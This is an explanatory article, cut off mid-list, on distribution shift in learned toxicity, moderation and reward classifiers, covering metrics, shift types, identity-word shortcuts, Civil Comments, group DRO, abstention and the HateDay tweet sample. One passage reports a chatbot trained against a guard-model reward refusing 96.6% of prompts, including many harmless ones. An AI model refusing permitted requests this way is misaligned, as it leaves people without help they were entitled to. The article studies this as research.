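# Distribution Shift in Learned Value Classifiers Used for Reward and Moderation

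## What value classifiers do and how their data can shift

A value classifier is a machine-learning model that learns from human judgments to score text as toxic, hateful, immoral, unsafe or preferred. Social media platforms use these classifiers to decide which posts to remove or send to a human reviewer. Chatbot companies use them to block requests and answers, and AI developers use them to reward good answers when training a language model. A value classifier learns from a particular collection of texts, which particular people judged at a particular time, and then scores texts from other sources. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it scores in use.

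### From human judgments to a score

To build a value classifier, developers collect texts and have people label them or compare them two at a time. They then train a model until its outputs agree with most of those judgments. The trained model can assign a score to any new text.

Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications and found that Twitter was the main source of data, largely because it was easy to access, and that English was the dominant language. Researchers typically collected posts by keyword, hashtag or location, then asked students, volunteers or paid crowdworkers to label them. The studies shared no common definition of what was being labelled. A classifier built this way is trained mostly on English tweets, many of them containing words the researchers had searched for.

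*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. The team first wrote content rules with five main categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and graded subcategories, so that a call for violence against a group ranks as more severe than a derogatory stereotype. Annotators labelled text by these rules, and the team held regular sessions to review cases on which annotators and auditors disagreed. The classifier is a small language model with eight separate outputs, one for each category or severe subcategory the team chose to detect.

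More recently, other models have taken over much of the labelling. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of guard models, which are moderation filters that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and are usually language models themselves. The training set held more than 1.19 million examples. Several Qwen language models voted on the labels of the unlabelled texts, and the developers checked the vote against a small set that people had labelled by hand, so the classifier still depends indirectly on human judgment.

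### Filters, thresholds and the counting of errors

A moderation filter compares the classifier's score with a threshold that the operator chooses. A score above the threshold triggers removal, blocking, down-ranking or human review. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful text, but also more harmless text.

Three rates describe how well a given threshold works. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Many papers combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low.

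Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. When Markov and colleagues sampled OpenAI's traffic at random, only 3.4% of the samples earned any undesired label. A filter that flagged nothing would be right about 97% of the time on such traffic, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a filter detects rare harms. On 10,000 such messages, a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag 306 of the 340 harmful messages and 483 of the 9,660 harmless ones. Its precision would be 39%, meaning that most of the messages it flagged were harmless. On a collection where 40% of texts are harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 92%.

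Average precision lets an evaluator make comparisons without choosing a threshold. The evaluator moves the threshold from the highest score to the lowest, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. Random guessing gives a value equal to the prevalence, the share of harmful items. An average precision of 0.4 is therefore no better than chance on a set where 40% of items are harmful, but far better than chance where 1% are.

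Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. Among texts that a well-calibrated classifier scores at 0.8, about 80% are harmful. A classifier can rank texts correctly and still be badly calibrated, which matters to anyone who sets a threshold by treating the score as a probability.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model is a value classifier whose score developers use to train a language model or to select among its outputs. The language model in training is called the policy model. Annotators for reward models seldom hand out numbers. They read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns those choices into scores:

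P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the two answers, and r(x,a) is the score that the reward model assigns to answer a. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for reward models that learn from comparisons. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is a language model of 72 billion parameters with one extra layer that outputs the score.

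The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted choice. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure and recommends testing reward models on held-out comparisons, calibration, and downstream results. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), which deals with reward models for images, instead presents scores of this type as absolute assessments suitable for thresholds and filtering. The formula supports the warning, since a cut-off on a Bradley–Terry score is meaningful only after someone has used separate labels to check which scores acceptable and unacceptable answers receive.

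Annotators disagree, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling their choices produces one score that reflects who took part and how the training procedure weighted them. The score therefore doesn't measure what people in general prefer.

The Qwen Team used its guard model, Qwen3Guard, as a reward as well as a filter, and the results show how much more is at risk in the second use. The team trained a small chatbot model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 for every response that Qwen3Guard rated safe and 0 otherwise. When the model answered without a reasoning step, the share of responses rated safe by WildGuard, an independent guard model, rose from 64.7% before training to 100% after it, and refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Of the 2,210 test prompts, 2,000 were harmful, so refusing was often the right response. But if the refusal rate covers the whole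 set, the model must also have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless requests.

A second reward added a helpfulness score, with a ceiling of −5 for any refusal and −10 for anything unsafe. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard still rated 98.1% of responses safe. The much larger model Qwen3-235B rated 86.5% safe, so the measured safety rate depends on which classifier is used.

A filter makes errors on texts that people were going to write anyway. Training a policy model against a reward model moves the policy's outputs towards texts the reward model overrates, so using the reward model changes the texts it has to score.

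### Four kinds of shift

Here, x is the whole text that a classifier scores and y is its correct label. P(x) describes how often each text appears, P(y|x) how probable each label is for a given text, and P(y) how common each label is overall. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers were using several names for one kind of shift and one name for several kinds. They define a shift as any difference in the joint distribution P(x,y) between training and use. Their definitions cover the first three kinds of shift below.

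**Covariate shift** means that P(x), the distribution of texts, changes while P(y|x), the probability of each label for a given text, stays the same. For example, the public datasets available to Markov and colleagues held mostly short passages, often from Wikipedia or Twitter, whereas OpenAI's traffic was much longer and contained worked examples for the language model to imitate. Such a shift can make a classifier less accurate even though no label has changed, because the classifier only approximates P(y|x), and approximates it best where it had plenty of training examples.

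Trained on about 90,000 public examples, the classifier had an average precision of only 0.417 for hate on OpenAI's traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised it to 0.551, and adding a further 60,000 labelled examples from the traffic itself raised it to 0.843. For self-harm, the three figures were 0.063, 0.086 and 0.621. The traffic examples improved precision far more than the synthetic ones, even though there were slightly fewer of them. However, the comparison does not isolate covariate shift, because each step also enlarged the training set and some public datasets used different definitions of harm.

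**Concept shift** means that P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. The sentence "I will kill you" counts as violence under OpenAI's rules, but a service for novelists might allow it. Tests of Qwen3Guard show the effect of such differences in rules. The model sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and an operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), much like choosing between two thresholds. On Aegis, a set of test prompts with strict rules, the largest version had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's test set, which has more permissive rules, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Neither mode worked well for both sets of rules, although this is not pure concept shift because the prompts in the two test sets also differ.

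**Prevalence shift** means that P(y) changes while P(x|y), the make-up of each class, stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it prior probability shift. For example, the share of hateful posts on a platform may triple after a terrorist attack, while the kinds of hateful post stay the same. This is the easiest of the four types to handle. If the new class shares are known, Bayes' theorem can be used to correct the classifier's probabilities, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains. A text with a 50% probability of being harmful in a collection where 40% of items are harmful has only about a 5% probability in one where 3.4% are.

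**Subpopulation shift** means that the groups in the data stay the same but their proportions change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying shift, models the data as a weighted mixture of groups in which only the weights change. Suppose a toxicity filter is 95% accurate on comments in standard English and 60% accurate on comments in some dialect. If the dialect makes up 2% of the training data, the filter's average accuracy on that data is 94.3%. On a forum where half the comments are in that dialect, its average accuracy is 77.5%.

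Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, is 60% in both places. It is useful because it stays the same when only the mix of groups changes. Overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the data, so changing those shares can never push it below the worst group's accuracy. This guarantee no longer holds if a new group appears. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models for *Change is Hard* and found that improving worst-group accuracy can worsen other measures, such as precision in the group where precision is lowest.

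### Why real shifts come mixed

Suppose a classifier is moved from newspaper comments to the chat of an online game. Messages are shorter and cover different topics. Insults that would start a quarrel under a news article pass as banter between teammates. The share of hostile messages is different, and so is the mix of ages and dialects. These four shifts happen at once, and the error count doesn't show which of them caused a given mistake.

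The definitions overlap. If one group's posts are harmful more often than another's, a change in the groups' proportions also changes P(y). A surge of posts containing slurs could mean that hate has become more common or that a different sort of text has arrived, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate prevalence shift from covariate shift. The two can easily occur together, as they did in OpenAI's labelling. About 40% of the texts that its team selected for labelling were undesired, against 3.4% of random ones. The team selected many texts because an earlier model had scored them high or had been unsure about them, which changed which harmful texts were in the set as well as how many.

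Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that cases in which P(x) and P(y|x) change together were rarer than the pure kinds of shift, and called them "impossible to solve". That may be too pessimistic, since an operator can always pay for fresh labels. Such cases also seem unlikely to be rarer in content moderation, where a new community usually brings both new texts and new norms. Misdiagnosing the shift leads to the wrong repair. For example, if the norms have changed, correcting for prevalence only rescales the classifier's wrong answers.

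### Biased labels are a separate fault

A classifier can fail without any shift if its labels were wrong from the start. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define label bias as a systematic mismatch between the observed label and what it should measure, where the mismatch differs between groups. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 20% of the harmless posts from one group as offensive, and 5% of everyone else's. A classifier that copies them perfectly will score 100% on a test set labelled by the same annotators, and its measured false positive rate will be zero for both groups. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that measures such as calibration and the false positive rate assume the test labels are correct, so standard checks cannot catch this problem.

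Collecting more data from the same annotators repeats the error. In experiments on simulated and real data, Li and colleagues found that more labels could make the bias worse, and that looking for the disadvantaged group by its lower measured performance could identify the wrong group. By their definition, label bias depends on what the label was supposed to capture, so nobody can establish it from the data alone. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a second round of labelling under different instructions. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes one such test, in which annotators became less likely to call a tweet offensive when they learned its likely dialect.

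Some examples have no agreed label to recover. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tried three ways of training on the annotators' votes in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, and none restored accuracy on posts at the border between hateful and merely offensive. Annotators who chose different labels for such a post had often highlighted much the same words in it, so they were drawing the line in different places based on the same evidence.

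### Shortcuts, and why a held-out test misses them

Covariate shift is a more serious problem because classifiers often rely on shortcuts instead of the features that make a text harmful. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to classify by position. Classifying by shape or by the number of white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons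 were smaller, so the network had no way to determine from those pictures which rule was intended.

Developers usually test a classifier on a random part of the collected data that they set aside before training. Because the split is random, every regularity in the training data also appears in the test data, including the accidental ones. If position and shape always go together, a rule about position and a rule about shape give the same answer on every test picture, so they get the same score. If the link is strong but imperfect, the test set will contain a few exceptions, but these may lower the classifier's accuracy by only a percentage point and go uninvestigated.

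Moderation data contain many such links. Markov and colleagues found that their model gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its examples of hate came from datasets of tweets. It could also mark the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful. Of the 21 training examples with that phrase, 17 were undesired. Names of identity groups are the best-known shortcut in toxicity data, and reward models use the length and format of an answer as shortcuts.

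The team discovered the "#" problem through red-teaming, in which people search for failures by hand. It also ran an automated check that deleted pieces of each text until the model's score fell below 0.8, which cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the key fragments found this way were unsafe, so the model was mostly using the right features. The rest included stray punctuation and long passages that the model seemed to have memorised.

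According to Geirhos and colleagues, larger datasets seldom solve the problem, because even very large and varied ones contain systematic biases. Changing the data to break a particular correlation works better, but only for shortcuts that someone has thought to look for. Qwen3Guard's developers paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the verb alone would not predict whether a prompt was unsafe. Many of OpenAI's synthetic examples similarly put either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket, into the same insulting sentence.

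## Civil Comments: accuracy on average and on comments that mention identity groups

An early toxicity classifier gave a high score to the sentence "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, traced the fault to the training data. They had trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion. Slides on the Data Council conference website give more examples. An announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival was opening scored 0.82, and a one-line definition of a Muslim scored 0.46.

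### How an identity word becomes a shortcut

In the Wikipedia data, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in the team's test set, which came from the same source, were toxic. Bayes' theorem then gives the share of comments containing the word that were toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

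*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports a similar figure from a direct count, with 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" labelled toxic. A classifier that flagged every such comment would be right more often than wrong on this data. The word "black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, which implies that about 11% of comments containing it were toxic, hardly more than the average for all comments.

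This can happen even when every label is correct. Most of the comments containing "gay" may have been abusive, but the data had too few harmless uses of the word for the model to learn that the abuse lay in the other words. The problem was worse for short comments such as "I am a gay man", because toxic comments tended to be short.

To fix this, the team added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. The passages contained the affected words, and the team added enough at each length to bring the share of toxic examples among texts with those words back to the average. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages. They then tested the models on 77,000 sentences generated by putting identity terms into templates, and added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. The total fell by 29% with the chosen passages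 and rose by 5% with the random ones, so the benefit came from breaking the link between these words and the toxic label. The model trained with the chosen passages ranked ordinary comments almost exactly as well as the original.

### Real comments with identity annotations

Sentences from templates are much simpler than what people post. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues therefore released a set of real comments with their 2019 paper, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The set is now known as Civil Comments, after the platform that had carried the comments on news sites. Crowdworkers rated the toxicity of about 1.8 million comments. For 450,000 of these, they also answered questions such as which genders or ethnicities the comment referred to. Human labeling picks up phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity words would miss.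 The team used models to find some of the 450,000 comments that were likely to mention an identity, so they are not a random sample.

Overall, 8.0% of the comments were toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mentioned women and 28.4% of those that mentioned homosexual people. The identity annotations record whom a comment is about, not who wrote it, so they cannot show whether a classifier penalises an author's dialect.

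Borkan and colleagues used the data to check Jigsaw's repair. They compared versions of Perspective, the toxicity classifier that Jigsaw offers to other websites, from before and after the repair. Their main metric was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A variant called BPSN AUC (for "background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic comments that do not mention a group with harmless comments that do. A low value means the classifier will wrongly flag many harmless comments that mention the group.

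On the template sentences, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" rose from 0.43 (worse than random) to 0.91. On real comments, the newer version did better for most groups when the comments were short, but performance changed little across comments of all lengths. The gains were mostly limited to cases covered by the harmless text the developers had added. They had added none about Black or Asian people, who were among the groups with no improvement even in short comments.

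### Sixteen groups in the WILDS benchmark

Koh and colleagues included the 450,000 annotated comments in their WILDS collection. They used eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) and split the comments that mention each into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 groups. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and a comment that mentions none belongs to no group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of the 16. Researchers still use worst-group accuracy to compare training methods, as in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

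The split by label is needed because a high accuracy on an identity as a whole can hide a classifier that never flags anything.

An average over all comments hides even more. Suppose that, of 10,000 comments, 9,500 mention no identity group and 500 mention one particular group, and that a classifier labels 96% of the 9,500 correctly, or 9,120 comments. Of the 500, 100 are toxic. The classifier catches 90 of these, but it also flags 200 of the 400 harmless ones.

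- Overall accuracy is (9,120 + 90 + 200) / 10,000 = 94.1%.
- Accuracy on harmless comments about the group is 200 / 400 = 50%.
- If the classifier handled those 400 comments as well as it handles the 9,500, overall accuracy would rise only to 95.9%.

A developer who tracked only average accuracy would see a difference of less than two points. Real groups can be even smaller. The WILDS test set has 133,782 comments, of which 520 are toxic and mention other religions. Misclassifying all 520 would lower average accuracy by 0.4 points.

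Koh and colleagues randomly assigned whole news articles to training or testing, so the mix of groups is much the same in both. Worst-group accuracy therefore describes a hypothetical shift, in which all the comments the classifier receives come from the group on which it is least accurate.

They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, in the ordinary way and obtained an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. The scarcity of toxic comments probably explains this gap more than the identity shortcut does, because a model that leans towards "harmless" does well on average when few comments are toxic. The weakest group was typically the toxic comments about other religions, where the model was missing abuse, whereas the shortcut should make it flag too much. Yang and colleagues, who sorted datasets by the kind of imbalance, listed Civil Comments under unequal classes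 and unequal group sizes, not under spurious correlation.

The shortcut is easier to see in models whose training corrects for the rarity of toxic comments. One such model wrongly flagged 27.8% of harmless comments that mentioned Black people, 26.6% of those that mentioned White people and 24.0% of those that mentioned LGBTQ people, compared with 7.4% of those that mentioned Christians. The shortcut may not be the only cause of these errors. Koh and colleagues point out that annotators may disagree more about comments on some groups, which would limit the accuracy of any classifier.

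### More direct tests of the shortcut

Adragna, Creager and colleagues, in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, tested for the shortcut by reversing the correlation between identity mentions and toxicity. They drew sets from Civil Comments in which half the comments were toxic and half mentioned a chosen identity. Mention and toxicity were both present or both absent in 80% of comments in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test set. Only the proportions changed, so this is a subpopulation shift.

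When the identity was Black, the accuracy of an ordinary classifier fell from 85.3% on comments like its training data to 48.2% on the test set, slightly worse than a coin toss. A rule that used only the identity would have scored about 10%, so the classifier had also learned something about toxicity. The team also tried invariant risk minimisation, which penalises a model for relying on features whose relationship to toxicity differs between the training sets. It reached 58.1%, partly by using comment length, which is another shortcut. The reversal was much more severe than any shift a platform is likely to encounter, but it shows that the classifier depended heavily on the identity.

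HateCheck, a test suite that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, also tests whether classifiers rely on keywords. It consists of 29 functional tests, each a batch of short sentences that isolates one kind of content. Eighteen contain hate, such as threats or slurs with altered spelling. The other 11 contain harmless text that shares words with hate, such as a slur that members of the group use for themselves, or a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Perspective and two classifiers based on the language model BERT often flagged the condemning replies as hateful. A classifier that reacted to keywords would make this error, because the reply repeats the remark's offensive words. Passing a test is weaker evidence about a classifier than failing one, because the sentences are short and simple. Other researchers have since used HateCheck as a comparison for tests on real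 posts.

Demographic disparities remain a concern with newer models. According to *When to Invoke* (2026), moderation is moving from purpose-built classifiers to general language models prompted to judge whether a text is toxic. The paper proposes a way to reduce the disparities in their answers.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss, where the loss is a penalty for each wrong or unsure prediction. If L_g is the average loss on group g and α_g is that group's share of the data, and the groups do not overlap, ordinary training minimises the weighted sum

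α_1 L_1 + α_2 L_2 + … + α_k L_k

A group with a 1% share contributes 1% of the weight, however badly the model does on it. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the largest of the losses instead:

max(L_1, L_2, …, L_k)

This is the same as preparing for the worst possible mix of groups, which consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. As with worst-group accuracy, the protection does not cover new groups.

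The training program gives each group a weight q_g. After each batch of examples, it multiplies q_g by exp(η L_g), where η is a small step size and L_g is the group's loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This shifts weight toward groups with higher losses. With η = 0.01 and constant losses of 0.9 and 0.2 on two groups, the first group's weight doubles relative to the second's in about 100 updates.

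Reweighting is simpler. The developer fixes the weights in advance, usually in inverse proportion to group size, or draws the same number of examples from each group. Either method can define groups by identity and label together, or by label alone, which needs no identity annotations in the training data. Koh and colleagues tried both groupings. The only identity information they used was whether a comment mentioned Black people, because harmless comments about Black people were wrongly flagged most often.

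| Training method | Groups used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Reweighting | Label | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | Label | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Reweighting | Label and mention of Black people | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Group DRO | Label and mention of Black people | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Almost all of the gain came from balancing toxic and harmless comments. Also using identity made no clear difference, since repeated runs of the same method varied by one or two points. Group DRO with 512 groups, one for every combination of label and identities, did about as well as the other versions. These methods lowered average accuracy by two to three points, which for reweighting by label meant about 3,200 more errors on the test set.

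Group DRO by label also reduces precision, which worst-group accuracy does not measure. The classifier trained this way caught 79.6% of toxic comments about Black people and wrongly flagged 27.8% of harmless ones. Given the numbers of toxic and harmless comments in the test set, about 43% of the comments it flagged about Black people were harmless. About 51% of the comments it flagged about Christians were harmless, even though the false positive rate was only 7.4%, because toxic comments about Christians are rarer.

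*A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports better results from larger models, whose gap between average and worst-group accuracy is a third to almost a half smaller than that of DistilBERT with group DRO. However, it describes taking the worst of eight subpopulations, whereas Koh and colleagues took the worst of 16 groups. If the eight were not split by label, the comparison favors the newer models.

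### Last-layer retraining, and whether the gains hold

A third approach retrains only the last layer of the network. The developer trains the whole model in the ordinary way, freezes every other layer, and then refits the last one on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. The idea is that ordinary training already extracts the useful features from the text, and only the last layer relies too much on the shortcut. Refitting one layer takes little compute, and only the data for this second step needs group labels.

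Yang and colleagues compared all of these methods on their own version of Civil Comments. They tuned every method, including ordinary training, over 16 random settings and ran each one with and without identity annotations. Without the annotations, the methods could only balance toxic comments against harmless ones. DFR and CRT in the table are two forms of last-layer retraining.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy with identity annotations | Worst-group accuracy without them |
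|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% | 63.2% |
| Group DRO | 70.6% | 61.5% |
| Reweighting | 72.5% | 59.3% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 69.6% | 64.4% |
| Last-layer retraining (CRT) | 71.1% | 67.8% |

The gains with identity annotations remain, although group DRO now adds 7 points instead of 14. Much of that drop comes from ordinary training scoring higher. None of the more elaborate methods in the table beats plain reweighting.

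Without the annotations, group DRO and reweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training, whereas in WILDS the same kind of balancing had raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points. Overcorrection may explain this. Giving toxic comments more weight helps a model that misses them, but too much weight makes it flag too many harmless comments, and a harmless group then has the lowest accuracy. A gentler reweighting, using the square root of the usual weights, reached 68.6% without identity annotations, which is consistent with this explanation. The result also suggests that these methods partly do the same thing as moving the threshold, which an operator can do without retraining.

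How developers choose the final model matters as much as how they train it. Training produces many candidate versions, and developers normally keep the one with the highest average accuracy on held-out data. On Civil Comments, Yang and colleagues found that this rule gave a worst-group accuracy 13.7 points below the best available version's. Choosing by accuracy on the worse of the two classes, toxic or harmless, reduced the gap to 3.2 points. Neither rule needs identity annotations.

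Last-layer retraining, which refits the final layer on balanced data, helped most on datasets with a spurious correlation or unequal classes, where it raised worst-group accuracy by an average of about 8 and 12 points respectively. It did not help where the main problem was that some groups were rare, because a new final layer cannot supply features that the rest of the network never learned.

### Letting the classifier abstain

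An operator can also let the classifier abstain when it is unsure and send those comments to human moderators. If p is the predicted probability that a comment is toxic, the classifier's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. The operator keeps the most confident decisions, and the share kept is called the coverage.

Abstention lowers the error rate only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. If a classifier relies on a shortcut, the reverse can be true for comments that mention a particular group. Suppose it classifies 60 of 100 such comments correctly, and its 50 least confident answers include 40 of the correct ones. If it abstains on those 50, only 20 of the remaining 50 answers are correct, so its accuracy on the group falls from 60% to 40%.

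Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real data. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell steadily as the classifier abstained more. On Civil Comments, where they grouped comments by toxicity and mention of Christianity, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, while average accuracy improved. When models were trained with group DRO, abstention improved accuracy on every group.

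In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained DistilBERT on 160,000 Civil Comments and tested it on 20,000. After ordinary training, the error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75% when the classifier abstained on the 30% of comments it was least certain about. After group DRO, however, the error rate rose as the classifier abstained more.

Surana's explanation is that group DRO broke the link between confidence and correctness. The average gap between the two grew from 1.3 percentage points to 13.4. The direction in which scores moved matters more for abstention than the size of this gap, because a classifier can be far too confident everywhere and still be least confident where it is wrong. Group DRO raised the scores of most harmless comments that mentioned an identity. If a harmless comment's score rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the classifier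 is still right but less confident, so it abstains. If another's rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the classifier is still wrong but more confident, so the error stays. Most actual changes were smaller, but 3.3% of harmless comments about White people scored above 0.99 after group DRO, compared with none after ordinary training.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Jones and colleagues attribute their good result to group DRO having made accuracy similar across groups before any abstention. This did not happen in Surana's experiment, where the error rate on comments about White people was 20.5 points higher than on comments that mention no identity group, compared with 19.9 points higher after ordinary training. Surana also notes that comments that mention no identity group still held 83% of the group weight. They made up 91% of the test data, so the method had shifted little weight to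 the identity groups. Batches of 16 comments seldom contain the rarer groups, which may be why the weights of those groups did not grow. Surana's result is good evidence that a failed run of group DRO can undermine abstention, but weak evidence that a successful run does.

When the classifier was trained ordinarily and allowed to abstain, the extra error on comments about men and women had almost disappeared at 70% coverage, but it was still 11.4 points on comments about White people. The classifier was confidently wrong about many of these comments, so human moderators would never have seen them.

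Changing the dataset hurt performance far more. When Surana ran the ordinary classifier, without retraining, on HateXplain, a set of social media posts, the AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Part of the drop comes from a different definition of the positive class, since Surana counted only hate speech as positive there and treated posts that were only offensive as harmless. The rest presumably comes from the move from news comments to social media, and balancing the identity groups in the training data does not prepare a classifier for that move.

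## HateDay: hate speech detectors tested on one ordinary day of Twitter

A hate speech classifier that does well on held-out posts from its own dataset often does badly on posts from another. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed studies of classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on another. The F1 scores of older neural networks fell by about 30 points or more, and those of BERT fell by 2 to 30 points depending on the pair of datasets. Many of these studies used a set of about 16,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016. Two papers from 2019 investigated what classifiers were learning from those tweets.

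### Authors, topics and definitions

*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) found that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data. A rule that recognised only those two users would have reached an F1 score of 87%.

The team re-tested two classifiers with published F1 scores of 93% and 94%. Mistakes in the original experiments had inflated both scores. One group had built its text features from the training and test data together, and the other had duplicated the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet appeared in both sets. Correcting these mistakes lowered the scores to 73% and 80%. When the team also kept each Twitter user's tweets out of one set if they appeared in the other, the scores fell to 44% and 35%.

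To fix this problem, Arango and colleagues limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from a second dataset. On a third dataset, the F1 score for hateful tweets then rose from about 21% to 53% for one classifier and 62% for the other. But about 42% of the tweets in the third dataset were hateful, so flagging every tweet would have scored 59%. The repaired classifiers had a precision of 45% and 48%, only slightly better than the 42% expected from flagging tweets at random.

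Topics can mislead a classifier just as authors can. Waseem and Hovy searched for tweets by keyword, and many of the sexist ones they found were about women as football commentators. In *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019), Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer trained a classifier on this data and ran it on 500 new tweets that contained "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were, so at least 13 of every 14 flags were wrong.

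Wiegand and colleagues also trained a classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. The one trained on the Waseem and Hovy data scored 80% on held-out tweets from the same source and between 53% and 62% on the other datasets. Two other datasets, one of Wikipedia comments and one of tweets, were random samples with extra abusive posts added. A classifier trained on either of these scored about 85% on the other, only a few points below its score on its own dataset. For this pair, at least, changing platforms made little difference, which suggests that how researchers select posts can matter more than where the posts come from.

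Definitions also differ between datasets. Yin and Zubiaga describe a 2020 comparison by Paula Fortuna and colleagues, who represented each label by the average word vector of its posts. Posts labelled "hate speech" in one dataset were very different from posts labelled "hate speech" in another. A drop in performance on a cross-dataset test can therefore reflect both covariate shift and concept shift. Shahi and Majchrzak report that extra training data from other datasets can help when the definitions and content are similar.

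All of these tests compared one curated collection with another. Abuse made up between 9.6% and 58.1% of each of the six datasets that Wiegand and colleagues used, far more than on a typical platform.

### The HateDay sample

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on ordinary tweets instead. They started with all public tweets from the 24 hours starting September 21, 2022, about 375 million. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 at random in each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They drew another 20,000 from each of four countries whose users tweet mainly in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya), for a total of 240,000 tweets.

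Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and each tweet received the majority label. Tweets counted as hateful if they attacked someone for a characteristic such as religion, gender or political affiliation, and as offensive if they contained insults or profanity but no such attack. The annotators had to reach a set level of agreement on practice posts before they began. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, although high agreement is easier when nearly every tweet is neutral.

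On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful. The team ran three kinds of detector on them:

- open-source classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, up to the five most downloaded for each language or country in August 2024;
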